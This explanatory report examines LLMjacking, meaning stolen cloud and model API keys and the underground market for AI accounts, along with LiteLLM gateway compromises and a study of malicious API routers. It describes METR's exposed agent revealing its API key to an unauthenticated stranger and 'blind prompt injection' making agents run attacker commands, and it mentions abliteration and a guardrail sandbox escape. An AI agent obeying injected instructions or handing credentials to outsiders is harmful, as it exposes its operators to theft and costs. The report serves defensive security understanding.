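Some intruders want computing power as well as access to models. Mandiant investigated one such case on Google Cloud. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the case on 8 September 2026, and the Japanese technology site @IT describes it in detail.

A developer had accidentally exposed a GitHub access token, and the intruder used it to get into the company's cloud. The intruder switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for companies, started powerful machines, and installed LiteLLM and the AI agent Manus. They made these services available to anyone on the internet and changed the firewall to let the traffic through. They also created a service account that could edit the company's cloud resources and copied the account's key, so cancelling the GitHub token would no longer have kept them out.

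The intruder then searched the company's database for more keys and set up a system that retrieved information from the company's data for a model to use. Finally, they applied for a larger quota of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and kept several large machines running at the company's expense.

Low limits cap a thief's spending, as in Sysdig's 2024 calculation, but only if the thief can't raise them. An intruder with broad rights over a cloud account can at least request an increase, and the owner may never see the request.

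@IT gives no figure for the bill, and the intruder's purpose is uncertain. The public services may have been for paying customers, but they would also have let the intruder connect from anywhere. The search through company data looks more like theft of information. Intruders who hijack computing power are not always ordinary criminals. LB.ua reports that Hultquist described other intruders who install their own models on companies' cloud servers, and that in one case they were a Chinese cyber-espionage group.

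Sysdig observed a similar mixture on AWS on 28 November 2025 and published its analysis in February 2026. According to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), the attacker found working credentials in public storage that held data for an AI system, and had administrator rights about eight minutes later. The attacker checked that the account was not recording prompts and then called nine different models. The attacker next tried five times to start one of AWS's large GPU machines, failed each time because AWS had none free, and settled for an older type.

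### The METR key theft

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, and used it for three weeks. In an account published on 31 August, METR (2026) explains how the theft happened and why nobody noticed.

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal machine rented from AWS and had built a dashboard to control them. The dashboard was meant to be reachable from the internet only after a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" it, meaning that an AI tool wrote most of the program from plain-language instructions. The program had a fail-open flaw, so when the login check failed, it let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the dashboard stayed open for several days.

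METR suspects the thief found it by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The thief then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent gave it. This took no skill in attacking models. The agent needed the key to work, and because there was no login, a stranger could give the agent instructions. The thief also added their own login key to the machine so they could come back.

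The stolen key worked only for models that were already public, and METR believes the thief saw no sensitive information. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the models' developer had given METR the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* therefore describes the figure as the credits' "commercial value rather than a direct financial loss". The developer, which METR doesn't name, still had to run the models.

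METR gives three reasons why it took so long to notice:

- Its evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, and staff were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing.
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the provider had turned away for exceeding a limit.
- It was not paying for the tokens, so no budget could run out, and there was no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

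When staff finally realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine, shut it down, replaced the credentials on it and told the developer. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and now reviews the security of programs that researchers want to make public.

In May, METR heard from an outside source that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced models. METR saw them test its public systems, try stolen passwords and try to trick its staff. The hackers made heavy use of AI agents to look for weaknesses. METR found no sign that they had obtained any private data. It sometimes has access to models that are not yet public, or that run without their usual safeguards, and a key to one of those could be worth far more to some buyers than the tokens charged to it.

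### Fast and slow use of stolen access

In February 2026 a small developer claimed on Reddit that a thief had used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up $82,314.44 in charges in two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reported the claim but could not confirm it.

| Case | Reported cost | Period | Average cost per hour |
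|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's victim | almost $1 million | under 8 hours | about $125,000 |
| Reddit user | $82,314 | 2 days | about $1,700 |
| METR | about $600,000 | about 3 weeks | about $1,200 |

The METR theft lasted for weeks, but it averaged nearly $29,000 a day, not much less than in the Reddit case. On an account that usually costs $6 a day, anyone who looked would notice that sum at once. At METR, the spending on evaluations hid it. A thief who wants to go unnoticed may therefore do better with a heavy user's key than with a small developer's, even without limiting their usage. An alert based on a fixed dollar amount would also need a very different threshold for each account.

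METR's figure is an average, so use may have been heavy on some days and light on others. In a 2024 experiment, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key on GitHub. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that thieves tried the key within minutes but began using it heavily only about 40 days later, when they sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. AWS warned Permiso about the leak on the first day, and a normal customer could have cancelled the key then, but Permiso left it active to see what would happen. Someone may therefore have a leaked key even if no large bill appears in the first week.

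A delay like this can also leave the owner without evidence. AWS's standard event history goes back 90 days, according to its *Resource Hijacking*, and customers have to set up a separate record to keep events longer. If a thief tests a key in January and first uses it heavily in May, the owner may no longer be able to find out how the theft began.

### LLMjacking compared with cryptojacking

Collier called LLMjacking the new cryptocurrency mining, but losses from the two build up at different speeds. What a miner costs the victim depends on how many machines the miner can take over or rent. Someone with a model key needs no machine in the victim's cloud and can send thousands of requests at the same time, until they reach the account's limits or someone stops them.

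The signs of an attack differ too. Mining keeps processors busy, so an administrator may notice that the company's machines have become slow. A hosted model runs on the provider's hardware, so nothing slows down at the victim's end unless the thief uses up the quota. Fortinet notes that a call to Bedrock with a stolen but valid credential looks the same to the API as a legitimate one. NIST, the American standards agency, makes the underlying point that an unchanging API key doesn't prove who is using it (cited in Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*).

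The owner can see changes in the account, such as a new user, a newly enabled service or a sudden rise in spending. This makes fast LLMjacking easier to notice than slow cryptomining, but the loss may already be large by the time someone reads the alert. If the victim checked only the monthly invoice, Jet Night's supplier could have finished weeks before the victim knew.

Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking because mixers turn stolen access into money quickly and at a high margin. That seems plausible, but miners can keep their coins and sell them later. Inference can't be stored, so a reseller earns nothing from a stolen key unless customers use it before the owner cancels it. Whether LLMjacking pays better depends on how many customers the mixers have, which is unknown.

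Some intruders may be able to both use the victim's models and mine cryptocurrency. The ones on Google Cloud and AWS also rented GPU machines, as a miner might. An alarm for unexpected GPU machines might have caught both of them, but it wouldn't detect someone who only sends requests with a stolen key.

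## The underground market for AI accounts and keys

Jet Night got at least some of its keys from people who break into companies. Some other sellers of cheap model access sell logins copied from infected computers, and some open accounts themselves to collect the free credit that providers give new customers. Neither method requires access to a company's cloud. In 2026 several security firms tried to measure this trade and reported steep rises in prices, sales and discussion. The firms counted different things, and at least one of the rises looks much smaller when compared with the same firm's other numbers.

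### What sellers offer

The simplest product is a username and password for an account with a paid plan. Kasada, which sells protection against bots and monitors criminal marketplaces, reports prices of $7 to $60 for AI accounts, depending on the level of access and how long it lasts (*Q2 2026 Threat Report*, 2026).

Sellers also trade session tokens, which buyers load into "anti-detect" browsers designed to get stolen logins past security checks. Kirk (2026), who works for the login software company Okta, reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that vendors advertise "checkers", which test whether a stolen token still works.

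API keys suit buyers who want to connect a program to a model rather than chat with it. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes a forum member offering "brokered" keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Other sellers give buyers a key to their own service, which relays requests to the model.

Sellers often list AI accounts alongside email accounts and tools for passing identity checks, according to a study by the security company Flare that Digitpatrox reprints. So AI accounts may be more a new item in existing shops than a new line of criminal business.

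### Stolen logins and the settings files of coding tools

Infostealer operators collect so much data that vendors give some of it away to attract subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines one free batch, which appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026, from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched it for login tokens and API keys by their known formats.

Okta concludes that most of the machines contained AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting Google's tokens, which were on 4,144 machines. Google uses one login for all its services, so a token that gives access to Gemini also gives access to a mailbox, and many of the machines' users may never have used Gemini. Anthropic's tokens, which were on 404 machines, or about 7 percent, are a better guide to how common AI accounts were.

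Of the 561 Anthropic tokens, 164 had not yet expired when the batch appeared. Some of those may have been useless, because a provider or employer can cancel a session early. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most from OpenAI.

The batch contained only 24 working API keys, for Gemini, OpenAI and two services that give access to many models. A free batch may understate the supply, since the operator or paying customers could have taken the most valuable keys first. Even a single key can be enough for a large theft, as happened at METR.

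Some infostealers now look specifically for these keys. Mitchell relates Google's finding that operators who used to copy browser profiles have begun to take the configuration files of coding assistants. A coding assistant needs its key every time it runs, and the quickest way to set one up is to paste the key into a plain text file. The file is normally in a standard place, so malware can go straight to it. Okta reports that newer infostealers search for keys in the OpenAI and Anthropic formats and carry a list of places where AI tools keep their settings. Kasada (2026) also mentions infostealers written specifically to take AI agents' configuration files. None of the three gives a number of victims.

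### Accounts opened to collect free credit

Other resellers claim they don't steal from customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude, which says on its website that it pools accounts with free credit. In July 2026 AWS was giving new customers $100 that they could spend on Bedrock, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Poison Claude sends each request through one of the pooled accounts and charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token.

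At those prices, a $100 credit sells for only $5 to $15, so sellers profit only if opening an account costs less than that. Part of that cost is the email address. According to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), lax fraud prevention at the big email providers is to blame for the huge number of fake addresses used for fraudulent accounts elsewhere, including on AI platforms.

Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* names Poison Claude as one of the marketplaces for stolen access. A reseller has reason to say its access comes from bonus credit rather than theft, but Okta also thinks Poison Claude's access probably comes from fraudulent sign-ups. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had only 881 users, 872 of them active. A similar mistake showed that another service, which claimed to use credit meant for startups, had fewer than 1,000.

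Companies that offer free trials bear some of the cost. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts, from 251 internet addresses, to sign up for an AI video service. Its technical post gives the dates as 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, but Kirk says the attempts took place within a single month this year. The "2023" is probably a misprint for 2026, which would mean the service received about 3,500 attempts a day rather than about 90.

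One vendor asked $40 for an account on this video service and said he had created the account himself. He argued that the provider was less likely to close it than a hacked account. This makes some sense, because the owner of a hacked account may complain. However, the vendor was a fraud, and a large criminal forum had already banned him.

Providers have begun to check users' identities. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would ask some new users for an official document and a live selfie. But Kasada found criminal groups advertising ways around such checks for more than 50 platforms, so the checks may only make fraudulent accounts more expensive.

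### Why people buy

Buyers are drawn by lower prices, but many people in China also can't buy direct access at all. Okta explains that China blocks some American models, while providers withhold others because of national security and fears that rivals will copy them. Chinese-language resellers seem to outnumber the English-language criminal ones and to operate on a much larger scale. The most common email domain among sign-ups at the video service belonged to a popular Chinese provider, which fits this pattern.

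There is less evidence about people banned by a provider. Rapid7, a security company, notes in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) that hijacked keys may let criminals get around restrictions tied to their own identities, but it doesn't describe anyone who did so.

Resellers also offer some privacy, since they take cryptocurrency, often ask for no personal details, and may hide the customer's internet address from the provider. But the reseller can read every prompt. Okta cites the blog ChinaTalk, which found that Chinese relays earn important extra income by selling customers' prompts. Some relays also tamper with the traffic.

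### Doubled prices and 90 percent discounts

In September, Google reported that average marketplace prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026. Mitchell writes that demand had risen sharply for logins to Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin, but doesn't give the starting price, the number of listings or the names of the marketplaces. According to CyberInsider, the report as a whole draws on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of attackers and activity detected on Google's own platforms.

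The average price can double without any product becoming more expensive. Suppose a shop sells nine accounts at $10 and one at $100, for an average of $19. If it later sells five of each at the same prices, the average rises to $55. A similar shift may have happened in 2026, as buyers turned to coding tools and more expensive plans.

Okta found resellers on forums and messaging apps offering 70 to 90 percent off official subscription prices. This range is only a rough guide, because Okta saw just over half a dozen services, which it calls a fraction of the market. Poison Claude's discount per token was larger, at 85 to 95 percent.

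These discounts are consistent with Google's finding. If a stolen account used to cost 10 percent of the official price and now costs 20 percent, its price has doubled, but the buyer still saves 80 percent.

### Testing Kasada's rise from 6 to 3,845 accounts a day

Kasada announced in April that daily sales of paid AI accounts on the marketplaces it monitors had risen from an average of six to 3,845 in the first quarter of 2026. It concluded that criminals had stopped experimenting with premium AI and now depended on it. In its public summaries, Kasada doesn't name the marketplaces, say how many sellers offered AI accounts or explain how it recognises a sale.

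If the marketplaces sold an average of 3,845 AI accounts a day for all 90 days, they sold about 346,000 that quarter. That is hard to reconcile with Kasada's other totals.

| What Kasada counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI accounts sold | First quarter of 2026 | about 346,000 (at 3,845 a day) |
| Stolen accounts traded | First quarter of 2026 | more than 564,000 |
| Sales tagged as verified or with two-factor login | First quarter of 2026 | 13.2 million |
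| All accounts sold | 2025 | about 13 million |
| AI accounts sold | Second quarter of 2026 | more than 14,000 |

The total of 564,000 comes from Kasada's *Q1 2026 Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers nine industries. *Inside the Account Fraud Economy* (2026), from RH-ISAC, a security association for retailers and hotels, breaks down four of them: retail, fast food, airlines and accommodation. Those four had 252,491 sales. Adding the 346,000 AI accounts gives about 598,500, which exceeds the total even without the other five industries.

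Kasada's revenue figure also conflicts with this sales estimate. At $7 each, the lowest price Kasada reported for the next quarter, 346,000 accounts would have brought in $2.4 million, but Kasada puts first-quarter revenue from all account sales at $1.2 million. Either the AI figure covers a different set of marketplaces, or 3,845 a day was the rate in a busy period and not the average for the quarter.

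Kasada may also have changed what it counts. Its *Q4 2025 Threat Intelligence Report* counts about 13 million sales in all of 2025, but Kasada reports 13.2 million "verified" sales in the following three months alone. If Kasada started monitoring new marketplaces, that could explain some of the rise from six a day. But it also reports that the supply of AI accounts was "essentially flat", and new marketplaces would normally have increased it.

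A few sellers could easily have caused the jump. In retail, 1,455 sellers sold 145,317 accounts, or about 100 each. At that rate, selling 346,000 AI accounts would have taken about 3,460 sellers, more than half of the 6,189 that Kasada tracked across all industries. Ten sellers could have reached the same total by selling 385 accounts a day each, and one large batch of fraudulent accounts might have supplied them all.

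Sales then fell by 96 percent, to 14,000 accounts in the second quarter, or about 154 a day. Kasada doesn't mention the fall and describes a spike that has "consolidated into a steady, high-volume market". Around 150 of the sellers it tracked dropped out between the two quarters, so a few bulk sellers may have left, or they may have stayed and run out of stock.

Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found a similar surge at about the same time. It counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026 across Telegram, 20 forums and five markets, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). But the count includes language models sold without safety rules, so it is evidence of growing interest but doesn't confirm Kasada's number of accounts. RH-ISAC also reports the 640-fold rise, but takes the figure from Kasada.

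Even 154 sales a day is about 26 times the original six, so the market probably grew. It is less clear that the buyers were criminals who depend on AI. Nearly 94 percent of second-quarter accounts were for ChatGPT, and many people without criminal plans would like a cheap subscription.

### What counts of forum posts can show

Bitsight, another security company, analysed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. Discussion of AI grew by 45 percent, and mentions of terms covering AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67 percent.

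Bitsight also counted mentions of ordinary crime terms to check whether the forums had simply become busier. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent and mentions of phishing by 8.5 percent, so a general increase in posting is an unlikely explanation. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7 percent, almost the same as phishing, so the drop is little evidence of anything specific to these chatbots.

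Help Net Security gives the percentage changes but not the number of mentions. If mentions of ransomware had fallen from 10,000 to 5,100 while mentions of AI rose from 1,000 to 1,450, criminals would still be discussing ransomware more than three times as often as AI.

Ransomware groups may also have moved their conversations elsewhere. In January 2026 the authorities seized RAMP, a forum where many of them met. Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026) describes how they scattered to other sites, some with restricted entry. The seizure came before Bitsight's study began, but groups may have kept moving during it. A gang that switches to a private channel disappears from the count even if it continues its attacks.

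A count of mentions also lumps together adverts, questions and complaints, all of which Sophos found in posts up to April 2026. Some forum members worried that AI would take away paid work such as writing malware, while others dismissed it and advised people to rely on their own skills. Many needed help with basic setup.

Sophos also saw that it takes little to look like a successful seller. Two newcomers to the marketplaces quickly attracted interest and endorsements when they offered AI access. Sophos hasn't confirmed what most sellers claim, and endorsements can come from friends or a seller's second account. Sophos describes individual posts without counting them, so we also can't tell from its report how common the doubts are.

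Mentions are a poor guide to sales as well. Bitsight had earlier counted 5.1 million mentions of Gemini and 1.4 million of ChatGPT, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but almost all the AI accounts in the sales Kasada recorded in the second quarter were for ChatGPT. Gemini is also the name of a cryptocurrency exchange, which may have inflated its count. Forum counts are more useful for noticing when criminals take up a new subject, such as MCP servers, than for estimating how much they buy.

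### Why prices rose while free models spread

Bitsight also found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek had climbed sharply. Anyone can download these models and run them on a rented server, where no provider checks the requests or bans the user. Forum members rank them by how readily they comply, and some remove the safety behaviour themselves using a technique called abliteration. Google found that prices for stolen accounts had more than doubled, even though free, uncensored models were available.

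Criminals may want commercial models because they are better than free ones. Some sellers of criminal chatbots use commercial models even though free ones would save them money. TechAfrica News (2026) relays Google's finding that Xanthorox, advertised as an independent AI, relied on commercial models. Rapid7 found that recent versions of WormGPT are often thin layers over other companies' models. One of Rapid7's examples, Mixtral, is an open-weight model, so these sellers may sometimes want convenience more than quality.

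Open-weight models also cost money to run, because the large ones need powerful GPUs. Resellers can therefore find buyers for discounted access even to models that anyone can download for free. Help Net Security describes a reseller who charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, 95 percent less than the official service's price of $1.12.

Some intruders run open-weight models on a victim's machines, as Hultquist described. They then don't need a stolen model key, but the victim still pays for the computing power. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an espionage group that Google suspects of doing this also kept its prompts hidden from the commercial providers.

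The two kinds of model may also appeal to different people. Help Net Security reports that skilled criminals are moving to open-weight models. Google describes a demand that is partly for coding tools, and Poison Claude gives its customers instructions for connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A programmer who wants cheap help with ordinary software, or who lives where Anthropic offers no service, gains little from a model without safety rules. This difference in buyers seems to best explain why both markets can grow at once, although nobody has surveyed them.

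It's unclear why prices doubled, and they might have risen even if demand hadn't. Okta says providers are raising their prices, and resellers who offer a fixed discount would raise theirs too. Providers are also closing more fraudulent accounts, which makes working ones scarcer. AI accounts may also have followed a wider trend, since Kasada found that average prices for stolen accounts rose in most industries in the second quarter.

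Researchers could help separate these causes by tracking the underground and official prices of one product, such as a month of the same ChatGPT plan. If the stolen version became more expensive while the official price stayed the same, scarcity or stronger demand would be the more likely reason. Google's average combines different products, so it can't be used to tell the causes apart.

Demand for keys may also grow as criminals use them for automated scanning, in addition to chatting and coding. Bitsight expects criminals to sell stolen keys specifically to power scanning tools such as MONST3R-AI. Open-weight models could do some of this work, but the buyer would then have to pay for the GPUs or steal them.

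## LiteLLM, API routers and fake tools

A company's AI gateway can hold the keys for every provider the company uses, so one break-in may expose them all, whereas a key copied from a developer's settings file usually opens an account with only one provider. In 2026 attackers got into gateways by planting malicious code in the software, exploiting flaws in it and guessing passwords on the servers where it ran. Several of them then installed the same cryptocurrency miners they might have put on any other server.

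### What a gateway holds

Most of the evidence concerns LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). A company enters its provider keys into LiteLLM once. LiteLLM then issues teams and programs "virtual keys", which work only at the LiteLLM gateway and can have spending limits. An administrator controls the system with a master key.

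With this setup, most employees never see the provider keys and so can't leak them, but the risk moves to the gateway. The owner can block a stolen virtual key at the gateway, but a stolen provider key works from anywhere, and the gateway's limits and logs don't apply to it.

A gateway may also have broad permissions in the company's cloud and connections to internal services through MCP servers, according to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. An intruder could use these to read company data without running a model. Microsoft (2026) adds that a gateway may hold database logins, and advises companies to guard it as carefully as their most sensitive password stores.

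LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*. Automated systems download a package again whenever they rebuild a program, so the number of users is far smaller. Still, LiteLLM is popular enough that someone who wanted to spread malware among developers might choose it even if they had no interest in language models.

### The poisoned packages of March 2026

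On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which developers install Python software. They gained the access to do this through Trivy, a software security scanner. Integrity360 traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous AI bot exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's project and stole a GitHub access token. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used access left over from that theft to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials.

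LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software. The altered scanner copied the token with which they published to PyPI, and the attackers could then upload packages without touching LiteLLM's source code. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give three reasons why this worked:

- The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that published new releases.
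- The publishing credentials were long-lived and stored where any program in that environment could read them.
- The developers had not fixed the version of Trivy they used, so they picked up the altered one automatically.

The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) nevertheless asks anyone who installed or upgraded the software before 16:00 to check their systems, because PyPI took until then to delete the packages.

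The hidden program searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and other secrets in the machine's settings. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain with a name that imitated LiteLLM's. VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that the security company Endor Labs also found that the program looked for cryptocurrency wallets and could spread to other machines. Version 1.82.8 included an extra file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if the user never opened LiteLLM.

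It's unclear how many machines installed either version. At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM averaged roughly 88,000 downloads every 40 minutes. The number of infected machines was probably well below that, since many projects specify an older version and one machine can download a package several times.

Companies that ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of everything the program needs, were safe because the image used specific, unchanging versions of its software. LiteLLM's own cloud service was also unaffected. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM from PyPI, some perhaps without knowing it, because agent frameworks and MCP tools can install it automatically.

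LiteLLM names no victims in its notice. TechCrunch reported on 31 March that the recruiting start-up Mercor said it had suffered an attack tied to LiteLLM (cited in CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised*, 2026). The connection to LiteLLM doesn't establish what the attackers took from Mercor or whether they used it to run any models.

The malware would have collected model keys, since developers often keep them in the places it searched. But TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through a security scanner that has nothing to do with language models, and the malware took anything a thief could sell or use for another break-in. LiteLLM may have attracted the group mainly because it was popular and the group could get its publishing token.

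### A flaw in LiteLLM's guardrail tester

Companies that removed the poisoned packages soon had another reason to update. LiteLLM had recommended going back to version 1.82.6 or earlier, and by 30 March it had released a clean version, 1.83.0. Both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 contained a security flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-40217, which became public on 10 April. LiteLLM fixed it on 15 April.

LiteLLM lets administrators write short programs as guardrails, for instance to remove personal data from prompts, and test them before use. The test ran the program on the gateway's server, in a sandbox meant to isolate it. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* explains that the sandbox relied on a list of forbidden words, which attackers could evade. In the default Docker image, a program that escaped the sandbox had full administrator rights.

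Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, already had decoys running when the fix came out, and the first probes arrived that day. By 24 May the decoys had received 569 requests from eight internet addresses. Of these, 520 were identical tests sent on 15 April to check whether a guessed key worked and whether the server would run code. Real attempts to escape the sandbox came in May and were much rarer.

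The visitors tried 47 different master keys, including the example key in LiteLLM's documentation. They sent one program meant to return the server's settings, where LiteLLM keeps the provider keys, and another that ran commands on the server. Zenity Labs replayed both against a vulnerable copy with a planted secret, and both worked. A company that had kept the example key and not yet updated LiteLLM could therefore have lost every provider key on the machine.

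This flaw was also behind the LiteLLM break-in in Google's November report. According to Help Net Security, the intruder used it to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. That description is odd because GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) states that, by default, an attacker must already have administrator access to reach the test page.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two more flaws that, together with this one, let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. Google's intruder may have used such a combination, or the victim may have changed the default settings. The difference matters to a company with many virtual keys in circulation, because with the combination, any one of them might be enough to take over the gateway.

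### Why intruders mined cryptocurrency on AI gateways

On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace noticed a server on AWS contacting known cryptomining services. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the server was called "LiteLLM-Proxy" and had permission to use models on Bedrock. The intruder had downloaded XMRig, a common mining program, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026).

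With that access, the intruder could probably have run expensive models and sold the output through a relay, as Jet Night's supplier did with stolen keys. Mining on one server would have earned very little by comparison. But the intruder may not have known what the server was for. ThreatCluster's *Cryptomining Attack Exploits AI Gateway Vulnerabilities in AWS* (2026) reports that the attackers got in by trying many passwords on a remote-login service open to the internet. Bots do this to all kinds of servers and can install a miner without anyone looking at what else is on the machine. The name "LiteLLM-Proxy" was a label in AWS that someone who logged in this way might not see.

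There are other explanations. The intruder might have had no buyer for model access, or might have started the miner first and planned to look around later. Darktrace escalated the case to its managed detection service, so the intruder may have run out of time. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, which reprints Darktrace's account, stresses where the mining took place and what else the machine could reach. Both are good reasons to protect gateways, but they don't show that the intruder wanted one.

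Microsoft investigated another LiteLLM gateway where the intruders clearly knew what they had found. They probably got in through a page for testing MCP server settings, which ran whatever command the settings contained. The page normally required a login, but a flaw in another component could let attackers bypass it. The intruders first collected the provider keys and master key from the running gateway, then prepared the server for mining and removed rival miners. They also used a stolen database login to copy the gateway's records of models and virtual keys.

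In a second case, intruders targeted RAGFlow, a program that lets a model answer questions from a company's documents. They altered it to send them a copy of every new provider key entered in the settings, and never installed a miner. An owner who discovered the theft and replaced the keys through the same settings page would have sent the intruders the new ones too, unless the owner had removed the alteration first.

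Microsoft's third case involved Kestra, which runs automated workflows and isn't limited to AI. The intruders searched neighbouring programs for passwords and keys and installed a miner.

| Case | How the intruders probably got in | Model keys | Cryptomining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace's LiteLLM gateway | Guessed password | No theft reported | Yes |
| Microsoft's LiteLLM gateway | Flaws in the gateway software | Stolen | Yes |
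| Microsoft's RAGFlow server | Unidentified flaw in RAGFlow | Altered settings page to copy new keys | None found |
| Microsoft's Kestra server | Flaw in Kestra | Searched for secrets in general | Yes |

Microsoft concludes that the attackers' goals were consistent across its three cases and included making money from the victims' computing power. The RAGFlow case doesn't fit that conclusion, because Microsoft's own investigators found no mining there. The two cases with the clearest theft of model keys involved software made specifically for language models, which is what we would expect if attackers adapt to what they find.

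Four cases are too few to show whether mining or key theft is more common. Mining on a gateway is also much easier to notice than a copied key, because miners keep contacting outside services that security companies recognise, so investigators may find many miners even if key theft is just as common.

### What Wiz's decoys recorded

Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several programs for building AI agents, and reported on 90 days of attacks. It doesn't give the number of attacks or attackers, so the report shows what attackers do but not how often they do it.

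Wiz saw attackers install a miner on its LiteLLM decoys by exploiting the same MCP test page as in Microsoft's case. They made the test appear to succeed and deleted the files they had used, leaving the miner running in memory. Other researchers have linked the same flaws to Qilin, a ransomware group. Such a group can make money by encrypting a company's files and demanding payment, even if the company has no model keys.

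Other visitors knew LiteLLM well enough to read the master key directly from the running program. They also checked which model the gateway was using, which Wiz thinks helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model or move on. This is some of the better evidence that attackers valued the AI access itself, although a person can use a ready-made tool without knowing how LiteLLM works.

Some attackers tried to bypass LiteLLM's login for MCP servers through a flaw that Wiz had discovered earlier in the year. The gateway let visitors in without restrictions when the login check failed, much like METR's dashboard. The attackers requested only a list of available models.

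Wiz also describes a technique it calls blind prompt injection. The attacker tells an AI agent to run a harmless command that contacts a server the attacker controls. If the server receives the request, the attacker knows the agent can run commands, even if the agent's reply doesn't mention the command. In successful attacks, the attacker went on to install a cryptocurrency miner.

Wiz has no copy of the prompts, however, so it reconstructed them from the programs that ran on the decoys and from publicly known attacks. The commands did run, but it's less certain that the prompts made a model run them, since some of the software can also execute commands in other ways. If Wiz is right, the attackers used prompts to make an AI agent run their commands, where earlier attackers would have exploited an ordinary software flaw.

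Judging by the miners, many intruders seem to have treated AI servers as ordinary, poorly protected computers. But Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that some visitors to its AI decoys used them to run their own AI agents against other targets. So some attackers are after AI access, while for others it is a bonus or irrelevant. A gateway that nobody outside the company can reach is safer from all of them.

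### The University of California study of API routers

A company that runs LiteLLM chooses its own administrators, whereas a developer who buys model access through a relay, or API router, trusts a stranger with every request. Besides reselling access, the stranger has a chance to attack the developer.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 such routers to see how many operators did so. Most of the team's listed institutions are US universities or companies, including UC Santa Barbara and UC San Diego, according to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026).

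When a coding agent sends a request to a model, the response may contain a command for the agent to run, such as one that installs a software package. The router receives this response first and can replace the package with a malicious one. The agent can't check whether the response was altered, because the providers don't sign their responses. A router can also copy any passwords or keys that pass through it without changing anything.

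Liu and colleagues sent requests containing planted AWS credentials and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and checked whether the answers came back altered. They found:

- Nine routers, or 2.1 percent, inserted malicious code into answers.
- Seventeen routers, or 4 percent, touched the planted AWS credentials.
- One router took cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet.

The count of nine may be too low. Two routers used tricks to avoid detection, and examples in *The Cost of Proxies* include waiting until a customer had sent 50 requests and attacking only agents that run commands without asking. A researcher who sends a few dozen requests could easily miss a router that waits for 50.

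The figure of seventeen may overcount dishonest operators. The researchers recorded activity on AWS after a credential had passed through a router, but a router may forward requests to other routers before they reach the model's provider, and anyone along the way could have copied the credential. The same uncertainty applies to the emptied wallet. The customer loses the money whether the thief is the operator they paid or someone further along the chain.

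#### How much traffic the 428 routers represent

The researchers bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One would expect to find suspicious services in these places, so the results are weak evidence about well-known companies such as OpenRouter, and even weaker evidence about gateways that companies run for their own staff.

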